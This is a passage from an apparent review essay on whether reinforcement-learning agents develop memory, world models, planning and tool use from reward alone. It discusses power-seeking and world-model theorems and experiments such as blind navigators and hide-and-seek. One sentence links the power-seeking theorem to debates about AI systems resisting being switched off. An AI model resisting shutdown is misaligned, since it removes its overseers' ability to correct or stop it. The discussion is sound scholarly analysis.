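Next, the researchers could keep the reward for marbles and build two houses. In one, the marbles lie in plain view, and in the other, someone puts them in closed cupboards while the robot watches. Remembering where the marbles went is useful only in the second house, so the emergence claim predicts better memory there. If robots from both houses remember equally well, their memory probably came from the network's design or from data.

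This test also deals with a problem that Roitblat takes from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice are left over where the arches meet. They were decorated later, but they look as though the architect planned the building around them. An ability can likewise be a by-product of a network's design, and someone may wrongly conclude that it developed because it brought reward.

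Comparing houses also lets researchers judge how rich an environment is before seeing the results, by asking how much reward a robot could get without the ability in question. If a robot with no memory can collect 95 of every 100 marbles, the house hardly requires memory, and a robot that doesn't develop memory there is not evidence against emergence. If a robot with no memory can collect only 20, the claim predicts that any robot that collects 90 has memory. In the worm experiments by Sorg and colleagues, for example, memory was useful, but an agent could manage without it.

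Moving things after training tests a separate question, whether a robot has learned a goal or a script. If the researchers move the sink, a robot that follows a script will take the plates to where the sink used to be. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. This requires an agent that is optimal and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can see everything that matters and freely redesign the environment. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

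### New tasks and controls

A trained robot may fail a test of an ability it has. If the task is to find a hidden key, the robot may not remember where the key went, or it may remember but have no reason to fetch it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these possibilities for language models by comparing how well a model does with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities. On the paper's scale, 0 is random performance and 1 is full use, so a model with poor abilities can still score 1.

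If a robot can't follow instructions, researchers could add a small reward for finding keys and see how quickly it learns. If it needs 50 attempts and an untrained robot needs 5,000, it probably learned something useful from collecting marbles. This is weaker evidence than success on the first attempt, because the new reward may have taught part of the ability.

Even a robot that finds the key at once may owe its success to something other than its reward. Roitblat recalls that behaviourists trained pigeons to peck a lit key for grain, and that researchers discovered only many years later that pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box without any reward. An experiment on emergence therefore needs robots that differ from the main one in a single respect:

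- An *untrained* robot has the same network but has learned nothing. Whatever it can do comes from the design.
- A *randomly rewarded* robot goes through the same training, but its rewards have nothing to do with its actions. It shows how much a robot can learn just from being in the house, for example by predicting what it will see next.
- A *pretrained* robot has learned from the same data as the main one, such as text or video, but has had no training on reward. If it already has the ability, the reward may only have made the main robot use it, which is elicitation.
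- A *directly supervised* robot learns the ability from correct answers. It shows what a purpose-built signal can achieve with the same network.

The randomly rewarded robot has no reason to open cupboards, so it may see much less of the house than a robot looking for marbles. To correct for this, researchers could train another network on the main robot's recorded experience, with the rewards shuffled.

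Suppose guessing would score 25% on the memory test, and the untrained robot scores 30%, the randomly rewarded one 50%, the main robot 75% and the supervised one 90%. Without the controls, the main robot's whole 50-point lead over guessing might seem to come from its reward. Only 25 of those points still do once it is compared with the randomly rewarded robot, and the supervised robot's score suggests that a special signal for memory could add another 15.

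The table gives the result each view predicts if that view is the main explanation of an ability. The emergence column assumes that the main robot gets a high return in a house that requires the ability.

| Test | Emergence | A signal for each ability | Built-in structure | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reward, keep the house | Ability appears under most rewards | Ability appears only when rewarded | Ability appears under any reward | Ability appears under any reward |
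| Keep the reward, make the ability useless | Ability weakens or never develops | No effect | Ability remains | Ability remains |
| Test the ability on new tasks | Success without a reward for it | Failure unless trained for it | Success | Success on tasks like the data |
| Untrained control | Fails | Fails | Succeeds or learns very quickly | Fails |
| Randomly rewarded control | Does much worse than the main robot | Fails, like the main robot | Does as well as the main robot | Does as well, given the same data |
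| Pretrained control | Does much worse than the main robot | Fails unless pretraining taught the ability | Does as well as the main robot | Does as well as the main robot |
| Directly supervised control | Little better than the main robot | Much better than the main robot | Little better than the main robot | Better only if the answers add information |

The encoding claim has no column because it is compatible with every result. Real results will probably be mixed, since a network's design, data and reward can all contribute to the same ability. The size of the differences therefore matters more than whether an ability is present.

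### Results that would count against emergence

The clearest evidence against the emergence claim would be a robot that collects nearly all the available reward in a house researchers had called rich in advance, but fails tests of memory and planning even when it has a reason to pass them. This would contradict the premise that a high return requires those abilities. If the researchers decided only afterwards that the house had been too simple, that would do little to weaken the evidence.

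If robots with different but equally difficult rewards developed very different abilities in the same house, that would cast doubt on the premise that many rewards require nearly the same abilities. If the randomly rewarded robots passed the tests as often as the others, the reward wouldn't explain the abilities shown in the tests.

A robot that never collects much reward is harder to interpret. Its failure counts only against the conjecture about learning by trial and error, and defenders can blame the learning algorithm. They may be right about any single failure, but this explanation becomes less convincing if better algorithms keep failing too, especially if a robot with the same network easily learns the ability under direct supervision. That would show that the network can learn the ability but did not learn it from the reward.

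## Do many different goals require the same abilities?

The argument for emergence depends on the premise that agents with many different rewards require much the same abilities. Experiments can test this only for particular rewards and environments, but several theorems cover whole classes of them. They prove that different goals, whether held by several agents or by one, require something in common, which ranges from a single move to a detailed model of the world.

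### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) holds the environment fixed and examines what the best behaviour looks like for most reward functions.

Suppose a robot at a fork can go left into a pantry, or right into a hall with doors to three other rooms. It stays forever in whichever room it enters. Each of the four rooms has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and there is no discounting, so only the final room matters. The best room is equally likely to be any of the four, and three are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

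The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and the largest is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues define "most" the same way, by taking any reward function, rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible order, and counting how many of the rearrangements favour each action.

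The theorem for discounted rewards has two conditions. First, there must be a way to swap pairs of states that turns every pattern of visits possible after going left into one possible after going right. Second, no other first move may lead to the states on either side. If both conditions hold, then for every reward function, going right is optimal under at least as many rearrangements as going left.

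Turner and colleagues concede that few environments have such exact symmetries. When future rewards aren't discounted, they need to compare only the sets of states where the agent could end up, which is a looser requirement. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, "game over" is one end state among thousands, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts. This is why the theorem comes up in debates about AI systems that resist being switched off.

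A small delay can break the symmetry. Suppose the hall has a reward of 0 and takes an extra step to cross, and the rewards in the rooms are uniform between 0 and 1. The robot should then go right only if γ times the best reward on the right exceeds the reward in the pantry. The probability of this is 3γ/4, which is about 0.68 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5 it is about 0.38, so most robots should go left.

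Even where the theorem applies, going right is a single move that a machine with no other abilities could make. The robot must then choose among the three rooms there. With uniform rewards, the best of them is worth 3/4 on average, but one chosen at random is worth only 1/2, the same as the pantry. The extra options are therefore useful only to a robot that can tell which room is best. An optimal policy picks the best room by definition, so the theorem assumes that ability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their conclusions to hold for such policies too, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

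Claims about "most" rewards are also a problem because they give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers choose rewards with some judgment, so a count of all possible rewards is a poor guide to the ones they will pick. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single state in which an agent is switched off with a large network of harmless states where it only counts sheep. By the same kind of counting, most rewards then favour going to Dreamland.

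The same trick works at the fork. Dividing the pantry into five corners, each a separate end state, puts five of the eight end states on the left, so going left becomes optimal with probability 5/8. But a sensible reward would probably treat all five corners alike, and then dividing the pantry makes no difference. The count therefore depends on how the environment is described as well as on what is in it.

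Thorstad also argues that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its rewards. This objection matters less for the emergence claim, which is about many rewards. Turner and colleagues' theorem considers rewards one at a time in a fixed environment, as the any-one reading of "diverse rewards" requires. But it shows only that agents with those rewards would often make the same choice, a much weaker result than showing that they would have the same abilities.

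Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closer to identifying an ability when it discusses information. An agent that looks before it acts can ignore what it saw, so free information never reduces the plans open to it. Whatever the agent's goal, the information can't lower the best result it can expect, and may raise it. Agents with very different goals therefore have a reason to see and remember.

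But looking and remembering usually take time or other resources. A robot that checks every cupboard has less time to clean. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve such trade-offs, and shows that we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals.

### What an agent has to remember

An older theorem seems to support a much stronger conclusion. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is about regulators, devices that keep a system under control, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If every good regulator had to contain a model of its system, even an agent with one simple goal would need to understand its world.

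Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't support their paper's title. Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the title and summary "may be the most misleading" of any mathematical paper he has seen. Conant and Ashby prove that the best regulator, if it has no needless randomness, always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. They count any such regulator as a model, so a device that just copies its input would qualify, as would one that gives the same response to everything.

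*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) objects that this definition includes systems that don't use an internal model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. This claim is more careful, but it is partly about the observer, so it doesn't show that the agent had to learn anything.

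Wentworth fixes this by making the agent store information before it knows what the information will be for. Suppose the kitchen robot sees clues every morning about whether a key is in the red drawer or the blue one. In the evening it may open one drawer, and it gets a reward of 1 if the key is there. It needs to remember only which drawer is more likely to hold the key. Clues that make the red drawer 70% likely lead to the same action as clues that make it 90% likely, so the robot can forget the difference.

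Now suppose that each evening somebody also offers the robot a guaranteed reward of varying size for leaving the drawers shut. If the offer is 0.8, the robot should refuse it when the red drawer is 90% likely to be the right one and accept it when the red drawer is 70% likely to be. If the offer could be any number between 0 and 1, any difference in probability might matter, so the robot has to remember the probability itself.

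The theorem generalises this example. It has four conditions:

- the agent makes the best possible decisions;
- information arrives in at least two stages, and the agent has to store some of it in between;
- the agent stores as little as it can without making worse decisions;
- for any two different beliefs that the early information could justify, some later situation calls for different actions.

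Wentworth proves that the information such an agent stores is equivalent to the probability of each possible state of the system, given what the agent saw, though the agent may encode these probabilities in any way. This is a much better reason to say that the agent has a model, because it couldn't discard any of this information without sometimes making a worse decision.

The third condition matters because a robot with unlimited memory could store the morning's video and interpret it in the evening. Silver and colleagues assume limited memory for a similar reason. The requirement to make perfect decisions is harder to defend for real agents.

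Wentworth describes the later information as determining which "game" the agent plays. If the games are different goals, the theorem fits the many-at-once reading. In the key example, however, only the offers change, while the robot's goal stays the same. A single reward can therefore require a model if the environment presents the agent with enough different decisions. This is good support for Silver and colleagues' emphasis on rich environments, although it doesn't show which real environments are rich enough.

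### One reward in many environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, also keep the reward the same but change the environment. They ask what an agent must know to choose well after each of a wide range of changes, without further training.

One proposed answer is a causal model, which describes what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together. For example, sour milk and a broken fridge often go together. A causal model also represents that breaking the fridge will turn the milk sour, whereas putting sour milk in the fridge won't break it.

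The proof works by watching for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the robot has to say whether the milk is sour, for a reward of 1 if it is right. The milk is sour with probability p = 0.3, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the robot that, with probability q, somebody has swapped the milk for sour milk. The total probability of sour milk is now

q + p(1 − q).

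A robot that knows its kitchen should change its answer from "fresh" to "sour" when this expression passes 1/2, at q = 2/7. An observer who sees the answer change there can set the expression equal to 1/2 and solve for p, which gives 0.3. If the observer repeats the test with the fridge off, the answer will change at a different value of q, because the fridge affects the milk. With only the radio off, it will still change at 2/7.

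Using many such tests, Richens and Everitt recover which variables affect which others, and by how much. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best possible, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments where a change has no effect on the best decision. It also covers only decisions that don't alter the parts of the environment the reward depends on. For instance, it covers the robot judging the milk but not putting it back in the fridge. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this last restriction.

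The theorem falls between the two readings of "diverse rewards", because one reward is enough but the agent has to cope with changes to every variable that affects that reward. A single rich world might provide some of this variety, as when Silver and colleagues' squirrel faces different weather or gets injured. But a squirrel doesn't have to cope with every possible change to get by, so it may need only part of the causal model.

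The model also covers only what affects the reward. A robot rewarded for judging milk has to understand the fridge, but it doesn't need to know about the marbles under the sofa. If another robot in the same house is rewarded for finding marbles, the two robots' models may hardly overlap. The premise that many rewards require the same abilities is therefore more plausible when the rewards share many causes, as hunger and reproduction do.

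Richens and Everitt cite *Reward is enough* when they suggest that causal models could explain how narrow training leads to general competence. An agent with a causal model has enough information to work out good decisions for any other goal that depends on the same variables. But they warn that an incentive to learn such a model doesn't mean that training on a simple reward will produce one. For example, if the fridge and its light always fail together during training, the robot can't learn from any amount of reward which of them keeps the milk fresh.

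### One agent with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a single agent given many goals in a fixed environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the sink and then turning on the tap, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short of the best.

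Richens and colleagues show how to extract a model from such an agent by giving it either-or goals. Suppose the button on the dishwasher works with an unknown probability p. An observer asks the robot to press it ten times and make the machine start either at most k times or more than k times. The robot has to commit to one of these results with its first move, say by turning left for "at most k" and right for "more than k".

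If p = 0.7, the machine starts at most six times with probability 0.35, and at most seven times with probability 0.62. A perfect robot will therefore turn right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. An observer who sees this can infer, without looking inside the robot, that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The observer could narrow the range by using more presses, and complete the model by asking similar questions about other states and actions.

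For an agent that meets the conditions, the error in each recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and half that for depth 401. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If a plate cracks with probability 0.001, the limit at depth 101 is almost five times that probability, so the robot may know very little about how often plates crack.

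Short-sighted agents are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal concerns only the next step, even perfect choices don't usefully narrow down the probabilities. An agent that picks the better of two buttons shows which is more likely to work, but it would make the same choice whether their chances were 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. Short-sightedness also mattered at the fork, where enough discounting removed the advantage of going right.

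In an experiment, agents were trained on records of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, so it can work on imperfect agents. The experiment doesn't test emergence from reward, because the agents learned from recorded data.

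People use "world model" in several senses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the systems given that name. Richens and colleagues mean only that one can calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. They don't claim that the agent plans with a model. Their result is still stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because the recovered probabilities have to match the real environment.

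The theorem supports the many-at-once reading, because it applies to one agent that can pursue many goals, not to an agent trained for a single goal. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, so moderately varied training might force an agent to learn enough for many other tasks. They also suggest that simple navigation, where an animal might die if it failed the first time, could explain abilities that biologists usually attribute to social life or uncertain food supplies. This suggestion is speculative, because even if an animal's model contains the information that social skill requires, the animal still has to work out how to use it.

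One difficult goal contains many smaller ones, as a defender of the any-one reading might point out, but pursuing them may not take the knowledge that the theorem requires. The cleaning robot has to reach the sink, load the dishwasher and start it, but it never has to predict how many times out of ten the button will work. It can keep pressing until the machine starts, which succeeds whether p is 0.7 or 0.2.

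*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2. For agents that don't randomise, its proof also works with much simpler goals. For example, an observer might ask whether the robot would rather bet that the first three presses all work or that the first one fails. If a perfect robot bets on three successes, p³ must be at least 1 − p, so p is at least 0.68. The error in a model built from such comparisons shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

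When the theorem is extended to agents that can't fully see their environment, even a completely blind robot could meet its conditions by making the right first move and then wandering at random. With no deadline, it would eventually press the button often enough. In the theorem's sense, this robot has a model of the world, even though it can't perceive anything or find its way anywhere. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The theorem fails if the goals concern only what the robot observes, since a robot that observes nothing then has nothing to learn about its surroundings.

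### Rewards that need no intelligence

Some rewards don't require a model or much other ability. If the reward is always 0, every policy is optimal, including one that drives the robot into walls. If the robot gets a point for each step on which it stands still, it only has to stand still, and a reward for spinning on the spot is no harder to earn.

These rewards are exceptions, but how rare they are depends on how one counts. Suppose a kitchen has 100 squares and the robot is rewarded for being on one of them. If it starts on that square, it can stay there, but it has to travel to any of the other 99. Turner and colleagues' method would therefore count 99 of the 100 rewards as requiring some navigation. But if the kitchen is otherwise empty, a fixed list of moves is enough for any of them. Nearly all rewards can therefore require the robot to move and yet require very little intelligence.

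The zero reward is a different sort of exception, because rearranging a list of zeros changes nothing. Tarsney excludes it by giving probability zero to goals under which every outcome is equally good, on the grounds that a system with such a goal hardly counts as an agent. That is reasonable, but it doesn't exclude the goal of standing still, under which some outcomes are better than others.

Any restriction that excludes easy rewards has to apply to the combination of reward and environment, because how hard a reward is to earn depends on both. A robot rewarded for standing still has an easy task in an empty kitchen. If children keep pushing it and its battery lasts only a day, staying on one square for a year may take good balance, a plan for getting power, and some skill at dealing with children.

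One could simply limit the emergence claim to combinations in which a high return requires intelligence, but that would make the first premise true by definition. The theorems suggest conditions that a researcher could check without first deciding which abilities should appear:

- The reward depends on consequences many steps ahead, and the discount rate is high enough for them to matter.
- Many parts of the environment affect the reward.
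- The agent faces varied situations in which different beliefs about the world call for different actions.
- No fixed routine earns nearly as much as the best policy.

Standing still in an empty kitchen meets none of these conditions. Collecting pebbles from changing beaches probably meets them all, and cleaning a kitchen may too, if the robot can't just lock the door. An agent may learn nothing even when the conditions hold, but one that succeeds is more likely to need a model of whatever affects its reward. Two rewards should then require similar knowledge to the extent that the same things affect both.

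Even so, none of these theorems is about language or social skill. A pebble collector would need those abilities only if other people or agents had a large enough effect on how many pebbles it could get.

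## Abilities that appeared in agents trained from scratch on reward

The theorems describe what a successful agent must know or do, but they don't show that training on reward will produce such an agent. Researchers have tested whether it does in simulated houses, puzzles and games, using neural networks that started with random weights and learned without human examples. In most of these experiments, the researchers later found an ability they hadn't directly rewarded.

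A high reward isn't evidence that an agent has an ability if the agent could have earned the reward more easily without that ability. Abel and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it remained to be seen whether reward can induce the right "attributes of cognition, not just behavior". In the more convincing experiments, researchers therefore also examine the agent's internal workings.

### A map in a blind agent's memory

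In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to reach a given point in a simulated house, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. The agents had no camera or touch sensor, and received only the goal's position and their own position and heading. Their memory was a standard recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and has no map-like structure built into it.

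The agents reached the goal on 95.1% of journeys in houses they had never visited. Their routes were only moderately efficient, with an average efficiency of 62.9%. Efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the agent walked, and a failed journey counts as 0. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even with an oracle to tell it which way to turn at each wall.

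Agents without memory almost never succeeded, so a high return in this environment requires memory. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. These agents had learned with unlimited memory, so shortening it may have disrupted them. Agents trained with a short memory from the start did better, but even those with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers had the resources to train, didn't match the originals.

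To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues waited until an agent had reached its goal, copied its memory into a second agent that had learned to use such memories, and sent the second agent on the same journey. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, 22 points higher than the first agent's. That gap is somewhat larger than the memory's own contribution, partly because the comparison left out journeys on which the first agent had failed. A fairer comparison is with a second agent that started with an empty memory, which was 13 points less efficient than the one with the copied memory.

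As a control, the researchers walked an untrained network with random settings along the first agent's route and transplanted that network's memory into the second agent instead. This was no more useful than an empty memory, so the network's design alone can't explain the result. The second agent took shortcuts through places where the first had never been, and did equally well on the return journey, so the first agent's memory must have contained more than a list of turns. A separate network could draw a rough floor plan from that memory. The open space it predicted overlapped with the real open space by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it used the untrained network's memory.

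The reward had no term for building a map, but it did give the agents a lot of help. Stopping at the goal earned 2.5. Every other step earned the reduction in walking distance to the goal, minus 0.001, so a step of 0.25 metres along the shortest route earned 0.249 and a step into a dead end earned a negative reward. The simulator needed a map of each training house to calculate this. It gave no reward in the test houses, so whatever an agent's memory contained about their layout had to come from the agent's own movements. Still, learning is much easier with such frequent feedback than with a reward only for arriving, so the experiment is weak evidence that agents can learn from sparse rewards.

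Two variations kept the task of reaching a point but made a map less useful. In one, agents trained in a single house with a fixed coordinate system. They learned almost perfect routes, didn't learn to follow walls, and failed on every journey in a new house. In the other, the agents had a depth camera, and the evidence for a map was mixed. Floor plans from the trained agent's memory overlapped slightly less with the real ones than those from an untrained agent's memory (40.1% against 42.9%), but they scored higher on a measure that gives open and blocked space equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that maps emerge only when there is no easier solution. Their conjecture fits the emergence claim, but they don't test it separately. They also used only one kind of goal, so the experiment can't show whether agents with other goals in the same houses would develop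 maps.

### Concepts in chess and plans in Sokoban

Drawing a floor plan from an agent's memory is an example of *probing*, in which researchers train a small separate model to predict something from a network's internal activity. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed for a broad range of human chess concepts. They found many of them and identified when in training and where in the network each one appeared. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, with a reward only for the result of each game, so it acquired these concepts without anyone naming them or showing it how people play.

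*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for chess concepts that people don't have. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it reflected features found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts. Knowledge missing from human play is unlikely to come from human data, and no designer could have written it into a reward. But Roitblat's point about AlphaZero's built-in rules and search also applies here.

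A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether their agent used the information by changing it and watching what the agent did. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent was *model-free*, meaning it had no explicit model of how its actions would change the board. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, needs the rules of the game to work out where each move leads.

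The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activity for a single square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the obvious route turned out to be blocked.

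For the main test, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activity to represent the agent as never using the short route and starting along the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% after random alterations of similar size. In levels where the agent chose how to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%, but overall the agent clearly acts on these plans.

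The plans also developed at about the same stage of training as a behavioural sign of planning, which was that the agent solved more puzzles when given extra time before moving. The researchers saved a copy of the agent after every million steps of training for the first 50 million, and made each copy wait five steps before its first move. Only copies with well-formed plans reliably solved more puzzles with the extra time.

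*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some parts of the network's memory each store future pushes in one direction. The connections between them extend a route from square to square, which requires some information about where each push will move a box. When the route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

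The design of these networks suits Sokoban. Their memory was a grid laid out like the board, and the agent Bush and colleagues studied ran three rounds of computation before every move. They also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They show that training on reward can produce planning, but they do not show which other rewards would produce it in the same puzzles.

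Rajan (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied model-free agents in an environment closer to the squirrel's, where they avoided predators while searching a large area for patches of food that ran out. Their behaviour was structured and looked like planning, although they had no special memory module or world model. This is weaker evidence than an intervention that changes a plan, but it shows that planning-like behaviour isn't limited to puzzles on a small grid.

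In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), an agent played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. As part of its training, it learned to predict its return from each situation. The researchers changed one detail of a situation at a time, watched how the prediction changed, and concluded that the agent had learned a model of the game as a by-product. But such predictions may fit more than one model. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that if two squares of a maze are equally far from the only goal, they have the same value, so the value of a move doesn't show which of the two squares it leads to.

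Other agents learn their world models mostly from signals besides reward. DreamerV2, an agent for Atari video games, trains its model to reconstruct the screen images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that the model relies heavily on those images. When the researchers stopped the reward from shaping the model's representations, the agent did worse on 22 games, better on 15 and about the same on 18. Its knowledge of the games is therefore poor evidence that such knowledge emerges from reward. The blind navigators are better evidence because they had no extra prediction tasks of this kind.

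### Tools in a game of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) put two teams of agents, hiders and seekers, in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite reward. The hiders had time to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. No agent got a reward for touching an object.

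At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million rounds of the game, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. Some 75 million rounds later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. After only another 10 million rounds, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. After 380 million rounds in total, the seekers learned to climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride the box to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

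The researchers hadn't expected the last two strategies, so they can't have written them into the reward. The behaviour also depended on the environment. With less random variation in the layout, fewer strategies emerged, and some were simpler, such as carrying a box around as a shield. Several variants of the game, with other objects and objectives, also led to tool use. This makes it less likely that tool use depends on one lucky choice of reward, although the variants changed the environment as well.

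The agents had some help from their designers, who gave them separate actions for grabbing and locking objects. A penalty of 10 for straying too far kept them in the play area. During training, the network that estimated each agent's return received information about the whole world, including whatever was hidden from the agent. Training also had to be on a large scale. The agents learned to defend against ramps with batches of 32,000 or more samples, but not with batches of 8,000 or 16,000.

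Competition helped too, because each new strategy gave the other team a new problem. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the reward-is-enough hypothesis turns the discovery of cognitive abilities into a problem of "extremely deep exploration". On this view, the hard part is getting an agent to try the right behaviour, and an opponent that keeps improving can push it to do so. The reward in hide-and-seek stayed the same throughout, so the role of competition is consistent with the emergence claim, but the other agents were an important part of what made the environment rich.

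To test whether the hiders and seekers had learned anything general, Baker and colleagues trained them on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with untrained networks and with agents that had been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations in a similar world.

| New task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
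| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | No better than untrained networks in the end, and slower to learn |

The last result is surprising, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about recognising objects and places, but that their skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek. The experiments with exploration rewards also give a rough test of what happens when the reward changes. Agents moved the boxes a lot when they were rewarded only for new arrangements of the boxes' positions, but much less when every detail of the world counted towards novelty. So in the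 same kind of world, how much the agents used the boxes depended on what the designer chose to reward.

### Harder terrain and more tasks

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) describes simulated bodies that learned to move over varied, demanding terrain. With deliberately simple rewards, they learned to jump, crouch and turn, behaviours that would have been hard to specify directly. The researchers suggested that a more complex environment can make learning easier, but they didn't claim that variety would always be enough.

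In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta and Savarese (2021) let the agents' bodies evolve too. Each agent learned to control its body by reinforcement learning, and evolution changed the bodies over many generations. Bodies that evolved in more complex environments made it easier to learn new tasks, so the ability was partly in the shape of the body. A learner that inherits a good body starts with structure that evolution provided, much as Marblestone argues that animals start with useful rewards. The result therefore supports the idea that demanding environments produce general abilities, but not the idea that one learner can acquire them all from reward.

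Experiments with many tasks are more relevant to the reading that intelligence arises from many rewards at once. XLand, the system in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), generated a huge variety of three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. Agents trained in it without human demonstrations became competent at many games they had never played. They failed completely on only a small percentage of the test tasks, and people couldn't do those tasks either.

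A later agent, AdA, also improved at new tasks as it practised them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-written tasks kept out of its training. Both improved with repeated attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly. AdA also improved with practice on more than 80% of a larger set of tasks. Learning a new game within a few attempts is a broad ability, and AdA showed it on games that its training had not rewarded.

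Both systems had help besides reward. In XLand, each generation of agents also learned from the best agent of the previous one, and the researchers revised their measure of progress as training went on. AdA had a teacher to learn from and a curriculum that selected its tasks. None of this help came from human players, but it makes the contribution of the variety of rewards hard to judge.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the number of training tasks more systematically. It compared a model-free agent with Skipper, an agent designed to plan through intermediate checkpoints. Both did better on unfamiliar tasks after training on more tasks, but the model-free agent could match Skipper only if it got a different task in every episode. Variety could therefore replace some built-in structure, but that much variety is seldom available outside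 a simulator.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes experiments in Banyan, a test environment with billions of tasks. When agents moved from one group of tasks to another, those with more varied training lost less performance. When the groups of tasks kept changing, a little variety helped agents learn each new group, but a lot made learning harder. This is a problem for anyone who hopes broad training will produce an agent that keeps learning, which Sutton thinks an agent in a big world must do.

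### Changing only the reward

Few experiments change only the reward, which would directly test whether intelligence could arise from any one of many rewards. In the two that come closest, agents with different goals learned much the same thing, but one experiment used very similar goals and the other used a very small environment.

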